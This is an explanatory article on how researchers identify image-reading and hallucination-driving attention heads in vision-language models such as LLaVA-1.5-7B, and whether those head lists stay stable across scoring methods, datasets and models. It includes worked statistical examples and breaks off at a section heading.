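# Stability of image-reading and hallucination-driving attention heads in vision-language models

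## What are image-reading heads and hallucination heads, and how are they found?

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and writes text in reply, such as a caption or an answer to a question. It usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors. A projector, which is a small network, converts those vectors into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the user's text and produces the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The converted vectors are called image tokens because they sit in the same sequence as the words. Developers start with a text-only language model, called the base language model, and train it further on images paired with text.

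Vision-language models sometimes hallucinate, describing objects that are not in the picture. Since 2024, several groups have looked for the source of these errors in the language model's individual attention heads, the small parallel units that move information from one token to another. Image-reading heads draw on the picture much more than other heads do, and the attention of a few picks out the object named in the text. Hallucination heads raise the probability of words that the image does not support, and switching one off lowers the probability of the wrong words more than that of the correct ones. Both labels rest on a score, and different groups use different scores.

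### Tokens, layers and heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B

Much of this work uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 with about seven billion parameters. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) chose it in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* because it is well known and hallucinates noticeably. Its base language model is Vicuna v1.5, according to *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced LLaVA-1.5. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes the other parts as a 24-layer vision encoder (CLIP ViT-L), which takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, and a two-layer projector. The model represents each image as a 24 × 24 grid of 576 tokens, each covering a patch of 14 × 14 pixels.

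Every token then passes through the 32 layers of the language model. Each layer has an attention step, in which a token takes in information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward step (the MLP), which processes each token separately. The attention step has 32 heads working in parallel, so the model has 32 × 32 = 1,024 heads in total. Papers usually draw them as a grid with the layer on one axis and the head number on the other. L14H24 is head 24 of layer 14.

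Each head turns every token into a query, a key and a value, vectors of 128 numbers each in a model of this size. To update the current token, the head compares that token's query q with the keys K of all the tokens up to that point and converts the matches into weights:

weights = softmax(q·Kᵀ / √128)

The softmax function makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors. The layer joins the outputs of its 32 heads, multiplies them by a matrix and adds the result to the token's existing vector. A head can therefore put most of its weight on image tokens and still contribute almost nothing, if those tokens' value vectors are close to zero.

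Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) study attention heads in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* because tokens exchange information only through attention. Any image information that affects a word in the answer must therefore pass through some head in some layer.

### What CHAIR, POPE and AMBER measure

Three tests supply nearly all the hallucination figures in this literature. CHAIR, the oldest, scores free captions. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) defines it as two rates:

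CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

CHAIR takes its ground truth from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined, labelled objects and human-written captions. It uses the outlines and captions together because either one alone misses objects and produces false alarms. The papers on attention heads compute CHAIRs over whole captions instead of sentences, which gives a long description more chances to fail. Yang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO photographs in at most 128 tokens each and measured a CHAIRs of 51.8% and a CHAIRi of 13.3%. This means about half the captions contained a wrong object, but only about one in seven or eight object mentions was wrong.

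Caption scoring is sensitive to the wording of the instruction and favours short captions, so *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) proposed POPE, a set of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", scored by accuracy, precision, recall and F1. POPE takes 500 images from each of three datasets, COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA. Each image gets three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent under each of three sampling rules, for a total of 27,000 questions according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). The rules choose absent objects at random, from the most frequent objects, or from objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. The last rule, called adversarial, might produce a question about a missing fork when the image shows a plate, which is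 hard for a model that relies on which objects usually appear together.

*AMBER* (2023) adds attributes (state, number, action) and relations between objects. On its yes/no questions, 2023 models had little trouble with existence, but the best reached an F1 of only about 0.8 on attributes, and most had an accuracy of around 0.7 on relations. AMBER also scores free descriptions of its 1,004 images, using its own version of CHAIR and a few related measures described in *Attention Reallocation* (2025). One of these, Cover, rewards captions for mentioning annotated objects, which guards against models that avoid mistakes by saying very little.

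COCO photographs lie under much of this, and under much of the head-finding too. That is a narrow diet of kitchens, streets and animals.

### Finding heads by their attention

The simplest approach is to look at where a head's attention weights fall. Kang and colleagues developed the most explicit method of this kind, but they used it for visual grounding (finding the image region that a phrase describes), not for studying hallucination.

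They give the model an image and a phrase and take the attention weights of the last text token, for instance the full stop after "the pizza closest to the mouth". Their reasoning is that in a model that works from left to right, the last token has had the chance to gather up the whole phrase. For each head they add up the weights a₁ … a₅₇₆ that fall on the image tokens:

S = a₁ + a₂ + … + a₅₇₆

This is the image-attention share for that token. They average it over 1,000 random image and phrase pairs from the training set of RefCOCO, a grounding dataset of COCO photographs, and sort the heads by the result. Most heads score low, and then the curve bends upward. They set the threshold τ at the sharpest bend, 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and drop every head below it. They also exclude the first two layers beforehand, because early layers work differently.

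A share of 0.24 is modest. A head that spread its weight evenly over a prompt with 576 image tokens and 40 text tokens would put about 94% of it on the image. Most heads in the model put far less there, and instead attend to text or to the opening tokens of the prompt, which often receive a lot of attention without carrying much meaning.

Heads that pass the threshold may still scatter their attention all over the picture, so the second criterion is spatial entropy. Kang and colleagues lay the 576 weights out as a 24 × 24 map and mark every cell above the map's mean. They group marked cells that touch, diagonals included, into clusters C₁ … C_N. Each cluster gets a proportion p, its number of cells divided by the number of all marked cells, and the entropy is

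H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_N log p_N)

The value is 0 when the marked cells form one compact cluster, and it rises as they break up into more clusters. A toy example with invented numbers and a 4 × 4 image illustrates this.

```
Head A               Head B               Head C
.01 .01 .01 .01      .10 .12 .01 .01      .11 .01 .01 .10
.01 .10 .12 .01      .09 .01 .01 .01      .01 .01 .01 .01
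.01 .09 .11 .01      .01 .01 .01 .01      .01 .01 .01 .01
.01 .01 .01 .01      .01 .01 .01 .11      .12 .01 .01 .09
```

All three heads have the same image-attention share, 0.54, and the same mean, 0.034, so each has four marked cells. In head A the four cells touch, which makes one cluster with p = 1 and H = 0. Head B has a cluster of three and a single cell in the opposite corner, so H = −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) ≈ 0.56. In head C the four cells are all separate and H = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. (Kang and colleagues write in their appendix that the score runs from 0 to 1. Nothing in the formula enforces that, as head C shows, though the ranking of heads does not depend on it.)

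A hypothetical head D has the same pattern as head A, but with every weight divided by ten. Its map marks the same four cells and its entropy is again 0, yet only 5.4% of its attention falls on the image. Entropy alone would rank head D equal to head A, but the threshold on S removes it.

For each of the 1,000 pairs, Kang and colleagues then select the ten remaining heads with the lowest entropy. A head's selection frequency is the share of pairs for which it is selected, averaged over five repetitions. The heads with the highest selection frequencies are the localization heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, L14H24 ranks first and L14H13 second. The top three heads stayed the same when the researchers changed τ or selected the N lowest-entropy heads for any N from 1 to 14.

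A neat cluster isn't necessarily on the right object, since a head might always attend to the centre of the photograph. Kang and colleagues checked this by measuring the overlap between each head's marked region and the object's true outline, using IoU (the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover). Heads with a higher selection frequency also had higher overlap, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model they tried.

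Stronger evidence came from using the heads to locate objects. Adding up the smoothed maps of the top three heads and drawing a box around the largest marked region got 86.5% of boxes right for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the RefCOCO validation set. Shikra-7B, which uses the same base language model but was trained to locate objects, got 87.0%. Three heads seem to be about the right number. On the related task of outlining the object, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 70.3 with one head, 74.2 with three, 74.1 with four and 65.4 with five.

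In LLaVA-1.5-13B, heads chosen by both attention sum and entropy gave 87.2% correct boxes, compared with 23.9% for attention sum alone and 31.3% for entropy alone. When Kang and colleagues dropped the frequency count and picked the best heads separately for each image, the figure fell to 67.4%. They explain that a head can produce a compact cluster in a given image for reasons unrelated to the phrase, and that counting over many images filters out these cases.

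There is good evidence that the attention of L14H24 tracks the object in the phrase, but this does not show that the head affects what the model writes. One result in the same paper hints that it may not. When Kang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B for the box on the RefCOCOg dataset, it was right 2.9% of the time, while the box from its three localization heads was right 82.3% of the time. The attention weights contain the location, but the model rarely states it correctly. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that in ordinary text generation these heads may give "only indirect support". The score is computed without intervening on the model, so it can show where a head attends but not whether the head affects the output. The score also requires image tokens that keep their grid layout, so models that pool the image into fewer tokens would need extra work to recover a map.

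### Finding heads by their output with and without the image

A head's weights say little about the size of what it contributes, and one way round this is to measure the output directly. He, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence*, run the model twice at the same point in the reply. The first run has the image and the text, the second has the text only, and the words written so far are the same in both. For head i in layer l the vision-aware head divergence (VHD) is the distance between the two outputs:

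VHD(l, i) = ‖ A(l, i | image, text) − A(l, i | text) ‖

A is the head's output vector, and the bars stand for Euclidean distance. When LLaVA-1.5 was given an image and the prompt "Please describe the image in detail", a few heads had much higher values than the others at the first word of the reply, and most barely changed.

He and colleagues also tested whether the score is related to hallucination. They summed the k highest values in each layer to get one number per generated word, Token-VHD, and tracked it over descriptions of 500 images from the CHAIR test. Hallucinated object words tended to have lower Token-VHD than correct ones. In one description of a dining table, the words for the table, vase and roses scored high at their first mention, while those for the hallucinated cup, bowl and chair scored low. This is a correlation across words, and it is reasonable to expect if the model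 relies on language patterns when it hallucinates.

VHD is a distance, so it doesn't distinguish heads that are more active with the image from heads that are more active without it. For example, a head with output (3, 0) with the image and (0, 0) without it has a VHD of 3, and so does a head with those outputs swapped. He et al. noticed heads of the second kind, whose activity surges when the image is removed, and saw that amplifying them would be counterproductive. They therefore set a head's VHD to zero when both its VHD and the squared size of its output without the image are more than one standard deviation above their layer means. This rule of thumb will miss heads of the second kind whose activity without the image is only moderately high.

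Removing the image also changes the input to every later layer. A head in layer 25 that puts no weight on image tokens will still change its output, and so have a high VHD, if heads in layer 15 have already copied visual information into the text tokens. A high VHD late in the network therefore shows that a head's output depends on the image, directly or indirectly, but not that the head reads the image tokens itself.

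The resulting selection differs considerably from that of Kang and colleagues. For each image, He and colleagues select the half of a layer's heads that score above the layer's median and double their output. In the LLaVA models they apply this to the second layer and the last 14, which comes to about 240 heads per image. Since every treated layer supplies 16 heads by definition, the selection cannot show which layers matter most. The scores also vary between images and between words of one reply, so there is no fixed list of heads to report. However, the method needs no labelled data and only one additional pass through the model.

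Anyone reusing head numbers from another paper should also check whether the numbering starts at zero or one. He et al. call the second layer "layer1", so they count from zero, while Kang et al. describe L14H24 as the 24th head in the 14th layer.

### Finding heads by removing them

Finding out whether a head changes the answer requires interfering with it and observing the result, because attention and output distance don't measure this. Yang and colleagues used ablation, which replaces the output of one component with zero and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

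They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 1,500 photographs from the COCO training set and compared each object word with the COCO labels. Words that matched counted as correct and the others as hallucinated. Then they fed the model its own description again with one component c removed, and recorded how much the probability of each hallucinated word dropped. The influence of c is the average drop over the m hallucinated words:

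I(c) = (1/m) · Σ [ P(word | whole model) − P(word | model without c) ]

Removing whole attention sublayers affected hallucinated words much more than removing feed-forward blocks, so the study then examined the 1,024 attention heads one by one.

Influence on wrong words is a poor guide for heads, though. A head that helps with grammar, or with nouns in general, will lower the probability of every object word when it goes. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract the same quantity for the correct words, and call the result the contrastive influence score:

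contrastive I(h) = I(h on hallucinated words) − I(h on correct words)

Two heads with invented figures show how the contrastive score works. Removing the first lowers the hallucinated "bench" from 0.40 to 0.34 and the correct "fence" from 0.70 to 0.69, so its score is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. Removing the second lowers "bench" by the same 0.06 but "fence" by 0.08, so its score is −0.02. The first is a hallucination head and the second ranks near the opposite end of the list, although plain influence, which counts only the drop in "bench", would rank them equally. When Yang and colleagues muted the top 20 heads under each score, the contrastive selection reduced hallucination in captions by nearly twice as much as the plain one.

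They count the k heads with the highest contrastive scores as a model's hallucination heads, without setting a threshold. They chose k = 20 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is 2% of its heads, and k = 10 for MiniGPT-4, another 7B model, where fewer heads stood out. Real effects are far smaller than in the example. The colour scale on their map of LLaVA-1.5-7B runs from −0.01 to 0.01, so even a prominent hallucination head changes the probability of a wrong word, relative to a correct one, by roughly one percentage point.

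A head can also get a high contrastive score by suppressing correct words while leaving hallucinated ones alone. Its second term is negative, so subtracting it raises the score. If removing the head leaves "bench" unchanged and raises "fence" by 0.05, the score is again 0.05. The list therefore does not separate heads that suppress correct words from heads that promote hallucinated ones.

Setting a head's output to zero is also crude. The output is rarely zero normally, so later layers receive input unlike any in training, which could account for part of the measured effect. The common alternative is to substitute the head's average output. Yang and colleagues tried both, and the two rankings of heads agreed closely (rank correlation 0.96). Measuring the change in log probability gave a correlation of 0.89. The ranking also hardly changed with 500 images instead of 1,000 (0.93). These checks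 support the measurement for this model, this prompt and COCO photographs.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, hallucination heads put 4.75 times as much attention on text as on the image, whereas the heads at the bottom of the contrastive ranking divide their attention more evenly. Yang and colleagues warn against identifying hallucination heads by this pattern instead of by their causal score, although it would take much less computation. Head 4 of layer 31, for example, attends almost entirely to text but has no influence on hallucination. They suggest that it is a general language head that keeps sentences fluent. The same caution applies to image-reading heads, since the share of attention a head puts on the image is weak evidence of its effect on the answer.

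The method uses COCO labels as ground truth, so a real object that the annotators missed counts as a hallucination. It also measures the probability of words the model had already written, with the preceding text held fixed, so it does not show how the model would have described the image if it had run without the head from the start.

### Activation patching

Ablation removes a component from a working model, while activation patching copies a component's activations from a correct run into an incorrect one. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, applied activation patching to five newer models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-v1.6-7B, using 1,000 adversarial POPE questions about objects not in the picture.

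Each question takes three kinds of run. In the clean run the model gets the image and the question as normal, and the researchers store what every component produces. In the corrupt run they add random noise to all the image tokens before the first layer, with three times the natural spread of those tokens, which is enough to bring accuracy down to chance. The patched run repeats the corrupt one with a single change: one component gets its stored clean value back. In all three they measure Δ, the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of the correct answer minus the logit of the incorrect one. The indirect effect of the component is

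IE = Δ(patched) − Δ(corrupt)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Δ is +3.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the corrupt run, and that restoring the attention step of layer 20 raises the corrupt run's Δ to +0.2. The noise lowered Δ by 4.0, and restoring this step recovers 1.2 of that, which is the indirect effect. By this measure, that one attention step can restore 30% of the lost visual information.

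Liu and colleagues then split the questions into those the model answered correctly and those where it said yes to an absent object, and compared each component's indirect effect between the two groups. They call the components with a clearly larger effect on correct answers the grounding pathway, and those with a larger effect on wrong answers the hallucination pathway. Each component is a whole attention step or a whole feed-forward step. LLaVA-v1.6-7B has 32 layers and so 64 components, of which 48 passed the test for one pathway or the other. These results don't identify individual heads, because a significant attention step's effect could come from one of its heads or from all of them. The procedure would work just as well on single heads, but it would need many more runs.

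The stored value comes from the model's own clean run, and the model sometimes answered wrongly in that run. On questions where the model hallucinated, restoring a grounding component pulled the answer towards the hallucinated yes. The average indirect effect of the grounding pathway was negative on these questions in all five models, though it was positive in all five on correct answers. So a large indirect effect shows that a component carries the model's interpretation of the image, which may be wrong.

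When Liu and colleagues used patching to restore a whole pathway at once, the effect was on average only about a third of the sum of the effects from restoring its components one at a time, because the components carry overlapping information. If single heads overlap in the same way, the remaining heads still supply the information when one is removed, so a head that helps read the image can score close to zero under ablation.

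## When do two lists of heads count as the same?

All of these methods rank heads, and most papers then keep only the top few. Researchers judge whether the heads are stable by comparing two such lists, made before and after a change such as new photographs, a different prompt or a larger model. They use "stable" for at least four different findings.

| Claim | What to measure | Where it makes sense |
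|---|---|---|
| The same head numbers turn up | Top-k overlap, Jaccard index | One model, or models trained from the same weights |
| The heads keep their order | Correlation over all heads | One model, or models trained from the same weights |
| The same kind of head turns up at a similar depth | Matched behaviour, normalised depth | Any two models |
| Changing the heads has the same effect | Change in the answers, compared with random heads | Any two models |

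L14H24 is the top localization head of LLaVA-1.5-7B. If it also ranks first on a new set of photographs, its number is stable. If an unrelated model has an equally good localization head in layer 16 of 36, the number differs, but the kind of head and its normalised depth match (14/32 and 16/36 are both about 0.44). If muting one list of 20 heads reduces hallucination as much as muting another list that shares only five heads with it, the effect is stable although most of the heads differ. Reusing a fix requires the same effect, which matching head numbers do not guarantee.

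### Overlap and correlation

Top-k overlap is the number of heads that two lists of the k highest-scoring heads share. The Jaccard index divides that number by the number of different heads across both lists. Two top-20 lists that share ten heads contain 30 different heads, so their Jaccard index is 10/30, or about 0.33, even though half the heads on each list are shared. Unequal list lengths also lower the index, so a top-10 list that lies wholly inside a top-20 list scores only 0.5.

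Correlation uses the scores of all the heads and needs no cut-off. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line, so a handful of heads with very large scores can dominate it. Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) first replaces each score with its rank. For n heads without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a head's two ranks.

Two lists can have a rank correlation near 1 and share none of their top 20 heads. Suppose a second recipe swaps the heads in places 1 to 20 of a 1,024-head list with those in places 21 to 40 and leaves the other 984 alone. Each of the 40 heads moves 20 places, so Σd² = 16,000 and ρ = 0.9999. The two top-20 lists then have no head in common, although the top-40 lists are identical. Conversely, if two recipes agree on the first 20 heads and put the remaining 1,004 in random order, the top-20 lists match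 completely but ρ is only about 0.06.

The robustness checks of Yang and colleagues need reading with this in mind. They found high correlations when they changed the type of ablation or switched to log probabilities, but they calculated these over all 1,024 heads and did not count how many of the top 20 hallucination heads survive either change. (Their text calls the figures Pearson correlations, while the labels on the plots call them Spearman.)

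Head scores are also noisy, because they come from a finite sample of images. Researchers can measure this noise with split-half correlation, which means dividing the images at random into two halves, scoring every head on each half and correlating the two sets of scores. The result is a practical ceiling on the agreement to expect between different prompts or datasets. The same procedure works with top-k overlap. Yang and colleagues compared scores from 500 images with scores from 1,000. If the 500 images were among the 1,000, this was a weaker check, because the two sets of scores shared data.

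### How much overlap would chance produce?

Two lists of k heads drawn at random from N heads share k²/N heads on average. For two top-20 lists from the 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B, that is 400/1,024 = 0.39. Random lists of this size share three or more heads only about six times in a thousand, so an overlap of three would be strong evidence of a real connection.

Random lists drawn from the whole network are the wrong comparison if both recipes tend to pick heads from the same part of it. Suppose both lists come entirely from the same ten layers, which hold 320 heads. Random lists from those layers share 400/320 = 1.25 heads on average, and they share three or more about 12% of the time. An overlap of three would then show little more than that both recipes tend to pick heads from those layers.

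More generally, if one list has aₗ heads in layer l and the other has bₗ, and each layer has H heads, the expected overlap is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / H

If two lists each contain two heads from each of the same ten layers, with 32 heads per layer, they share an average of 10 × 4/32 = 1.25 heads by chance. With five heads from each of the same four layers, the average is 4 × 25/32 = 3.1. Lists concentrated in fewer shared layers therefore overlap more by chance.

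A layer-matched control deals with this. The researcher draws many random lists with the same number of heads in each layer as the real list, and checks where the real result falls among the random results. The random lists must be allowed to include heads from the real list in an overlap test, but in a test that switches heads off it makes more sense to exclude those heads, as *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) did for every head list it tested.

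The number of random lists also limits how strong the evidence can look. Kadir and Sonntag compute p = (b + 1)/(R + 1), where R is the number of random lists and b is how many of them do at least as well as the real one. The smallest possible p is therefore 0.048 with 20 random lists and 0.004 with 250. Some papers use a single random list as their baseline, which cannot show how much random lists vary.

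### Why head numbers mean nothing in an unrelated model

The 14 in L14H24 has a meaning that carries over to other models, because layers run one after another. The 24 does not. The reason is in the formula for a layer's attention step, which *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) writes as a sum over heads:

output = Σᵢ softmax( XQᵢ(XKᵢ)ᵀ / √d ) · XVᵢOᵢ

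X is the layer's input, and d is the length of a head's query and key vectors. Qᵢ, Kᵢ and Vᵢ are the weight matrices that produce the queries, keys and values of head i, and Oᵢ is that head's part of the output matrix. Swapping the four matrices of head 24 with those of head 3 changes the order of two terms in the sum but not the total. The network gives the same answer to every input, but the head that was L14H24 is now L14H3.

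Reordering a layer's attention heads without changing its behavior requires reordering the query, key, value and output matrices together. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) proves that reordering only the queries, keys and values reorders the output in the same way, so the output matrix needs the matching change to cancel it. A layer with 32 heads has 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, possible head orders, and all of them behave identically.

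When a language model is trained from random weights, the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If two separately trained models both develop a head that finds the named object, its position in the layer depends on each model's starting weights. The two lists of heads should therefore share about as many head numbers as expected by chance, even if the models work in exactly the same way, so a low count is no evidence that their heads differ in kind. Models built on the same base language model are an exception, because their heads start out in the same positions.

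### Matching heads by what they do

The alternative is to compare behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a study of text-only models, defines universal heads as heads with the same attention patterns in different models. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) tests whether models with the same architecture and data but different random starts develop the same heads. It compares the heads' attention matrices, because these describe relations between tokens and both models receive the same tokens.

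Most other quantities inside a head are not directly comparable. A corresponding change to the key matrix can cancel the effect of multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix, so two heads can attend identically even when their query vectors are very different.

To compare two vision-language models, a researcher might give both the same photographs and phrases, then convert each head's image attention to a common grid, since different vision encoders cut an image into different numbers of tokens. The researcher could then compute the similarity between every head in one model and every head in the other, pair the most similar ones, and check whether the partners of the first model's top 20 heads rank highly in the second model.

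Matching heads by similarity has its own chance level. Each head is matched to the most similar of perhaps a thousand candidates, so even a head with no real counterpart will have a fairly similar partner. The similarity of the matched top heads therefore has to be compared with that of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, matched in the same way.

A one-to-one match may also not exist. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that one head can be split into two without changing the layer's output. For example, two heads with the same attention could write 30% and 70% of what the single head wrote. A one-to-one match would leave one of them without a partner, and each would look less important than the original head under ablation.

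Two heads with the same attention pattern can still produce different outputs, because their value matrices may differ. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* therefore examines both the attention patterns of its heads and what they write.

### Does the recipe change the list?

Before asking whether heads survive a change of model, it is worth asking whether they survive a change of method on one model. Kadir and Sonntag tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B. Each of their scores ranks heads by the attention they send to the correct part of an image, and they varied three details of the score:

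- The corpus was either comic panels or COCO photographs, set side by side in strips of six.
- The query either asked what was happening in a numbered panel or asked the model to find an object, such as a truck.
- The attention source, meaning the tokens whose attention they read, was the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the query, or the tokens of the generated answer.

The combinations make 12 recipes, including those from two published papers. Kadir and Sonntag took the top 100 heads from each recipe and counted how many stayed in the top 100 when one detail changed.

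| What changes | Heads shared, out of 100 (median and range) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the same data) | 96–99 |
| Corpus | 84 (78–91) |
| Query type | 55 (35–79) |
| Attention source | 49 (36–79) |

The scores are very reproducible, but about half the list changes when the researcher reads attention from a different token. The two lists share 49 heads, which may be weaker agreement than it looks. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, so two random lists of 100 would share about 9 heads, but about 31 if both were drawn from the same ten layers. The more the real lists cluster in the same layers, the more of their overlap could be due to chance.

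The two lists from LLaVA-1.5-7B also differ in attention source. Kang and colleagues measured attention from the last text token of a short phrase, while Yang and colleagues measured effects on object words in the middle of a caption. Nobody appears to have published the overlap between the two lists, although both groups ranked the same 1,024 heads.

Scoring heads by their output instead of their attention changes the list by a similar amount. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave four models several photographs and a question about one of them, such as the one with a zebra. They then scored each head at the word "zebra". Pointer heads send more attention to the correct photograph than to any other. To find writer heads, they trained a small network for each head to pick out the correct photograph from the head's output alone. The best pointer head attended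 most to the correct photograph 87% to 92% of the time, compared with 18% for guessing. But the top 100 pointers and the top 100 writers shared only 35 to 47 heads.

Some of that gap could come from the test. Park and colleagues scored writers on a pool of 1,200 photographs, a much harder task than choosing among the few in the prompt, and a trained probe adds noise. But their ablations suggest the difference is real. Removing heads on both lists hurt the models' answers most consistently, while the effect of removing heads that were only pointers or only writers was harder to distinguish from that of removing random heads.

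The results of methods that remove heads also depend on their settings. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that removing one head at a time barely changed the answer for most samples. Its proposed method removes 75% of the heads at once so that the remaining heads cannot easily compensate for a missing one. In tests of proportions from 12.5% to 87.5%, those above 50% needed fewer heads to account for the model's behaviour.

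### Image tokens that attract attention but carry little

Any method for choosing heads by their share of attention on the image assumes that attention to the image is attention to its content. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies image tokens for which this is false. The study converted each image token's vector into its nearest word at every layer. For an ordinary token on a phone, the nearest words are nonsense at first and become words like "phone" after about layer 20. For certain background tokens, which the paper calls inert, the nearest word is the same meaningless one, such as "kwiet", through most of the network. Inert tokens make up about 1% of the image tokens examined, but about three quarters of them are among the 5% that receive the most attention. Removing them hardly affected POPE scores.

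Chen and colleagues therefore rank heads by their attention to image tokens that are not inert. Suppose, hypothetically, that one head puts 0.30 of its attention on the image, including 0.25 on inert tokens, and another puts 0.20 on the image and none on inert tokens. The first head ranks higher by total image attention (0.30 against 0.20), but the second ranks higher by the corrected score (0.20 against 0.05).

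Spatial entropy would not necessarily catch the first kind of head. If a head always fixes on a single inert token, its map has one marked cell and could get an entropy of 0, the best possible value, in image after image. Kang and colleagues' comparison of the marked regions with the true outlines of the objects protects better against such heads.

Chen and colleagues chose heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B by either the corrected score or plain image attention, then strengthened the image attention of the chosen heads. With the corrected score, 18.2% of captions had a hallucinated object. With plain image attention only 7.8% did, but the F1 score of the captions fell from 76.7 to 65.8. The score on the reasoning part of MME, a general test of vision-language models, fell to 277, compared with 328 for the corrected selection and 323 for the unmodified model. The two lists must therefore differ enough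 to change the results, though Chen and colleagues do not report how many heads the lists share.

Researchers also disagree on which tokens to exclude. An earlier method uses unusually large values in token vectors to identify visual attention sinks, which are image tokens that attract attention but contribute little. The Jaccard index between these sinks and the inert tokens was 0.44, and the earlier method missed 43% of the inert tokens. These figures compare image tokens, not heads, but excluding one set instead of the other could change how heads are ranked.

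### Where the list is cut

The length of the list also varies widely between papers. Kang and colleagues use three heads, Yang and colleagues 20, Kadir and Sonntag mostly 100, and Chen and colleagues 450 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is 44% of its heads. Two random lists of 450 heads from that model would share about 198.

The number of heads can vary even within one paper. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Yang and colleagues use 20 hallucination heads in their generation-time fix and 30 in their fine-tuning method. They also count 42 "salient" heads, meaning those with at least a quarter of the highest contrastive score. They settled on 20 because switching off more heads reduced hallucination further but made the captions worse, so the cut-off reflects this trade-off rather than a gap in the scores.

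Longer lists tend to make agreement look better. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the two published recipes that Kadir and Sonntag compared share only 2 of their top 20 heads. When the same two combinations of query and attention source are both applied to comics, they share 38 of their top 100. The overlaps are 10% and 38%, but random lists of these lengths from this model would share an average of 0.35 and 8.7 heads, so both overlaps are roughly four to six times the chance level. An overlap reported at a single list length k is hard to interpret without its chance level.

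Chen and colleagues' robustness checks have the opposite problem. They varied their two thresholds by 20% in each direction and the number of calibration images from 10 to 1,000, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object stayed between 17.8% and 18.8%. This is good evidence that the effect is stable on that model, but weak evidence that the same heads were chosen each time, because a fix that covers 44% of the heads can have a similar effect even when many of them are replaced by others.

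### Two meanings of "the same effect"

Effects also depend on the test. Kadir and Sonntag ran two tests on each of their 12 lists. The first measures necessity. The model chooses among four labels for a photograph while the researchers block the listed heads from attending to any image token. The score is the drop in the probability of the correct label, minus the drop when the photograph is unrelated to all four labels. The second measures steerability. The researchers force the listed heads to attend to one picture in a grid of four, and check whether the correct answer becomes more likely when that picture is the right one than when it is a wrong one.

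The two lists from "find the object" queries, read at the query tokens, had necessity scores of 0.116 (comics) and 0.126 (COCO). Their layer-matched random lists scored almost exactly zero. None of the 250 random lists reached either score, and the result held when the random heads were also matched on how much they attend to the image. None of the lists read at the last prompt token scored higher than all of its random controls.

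In the steering test, by contrast, none of the 12 lists did significantly better than random heads from the same layers. The COCO list scored 0.148, and its layer-matched random lists averaged 0.147. Single random lists scored from −0.34 to +0.84, so a comparison with only one of them could have supported almost any conclusion. Kadir and Sonntag limit their steering result to the strength they used, which pushes the heads' attention almost entirely onto the chosen picture. That strength is the default in the published code of one earlier method. Weaker steering might separate the lists better.

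## Do the same heads turn up from image to image and prompt to prompt?

Head scores averaged over many images are very stable when the model and scoring method stay fixed, as Kadir and Sonntag showed by comparing two random halves of the same data. But the average can stay the same while the heads involved change from one image to the next, and a fix for hallucination has to work on each image and prompt.

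### How each head divides its attention on average

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, measured how heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B divide their attention on average. At each word of interest, they split a head's attention into four shares that add up to 1: the system prompt (the fixed instructions at the start), the image, the user's text, and the words the model has already written. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this gives 4,096 numbers per word across all heads.

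They collected these shares in two settings. In the first, the models described 500 COCO photographs, and the researchers checked each object noun against the COCO labels. The second used 9,000 POPE questions about the same photographs. The researchers fed the models both answers, yes and no, and recorded the attention at the answer word, so every question supplied one correct answer and one wrong one.

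Wang and colleagues call a head's average shares over correct words its faithful role. The split-half correlation of these roles was at least 0.9999 for both models in both settings. They also report that the differences between heads were 98 to 853 times as large as the noise in the estimate for a single head.

These two results are close to being the same result. If the spread between heads is s times the noise, the split-half correlation is about

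r ≈ s² / (s² + 1)

and s = 98 already gives 0.9999. So the correlation is high because heads differ a lot from one another and because the researchers averaged over many words. It says little about how much one head varies from word to word. The test may also be easier than it looks. POPE asks 18 questions about each of the 500 photographs, and Wang and colleagues describe the division of the correct words as random, without any grouping by photograph. If so, most photographs contributed to both halves.

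### Do the same heads change when the model hallucinates?

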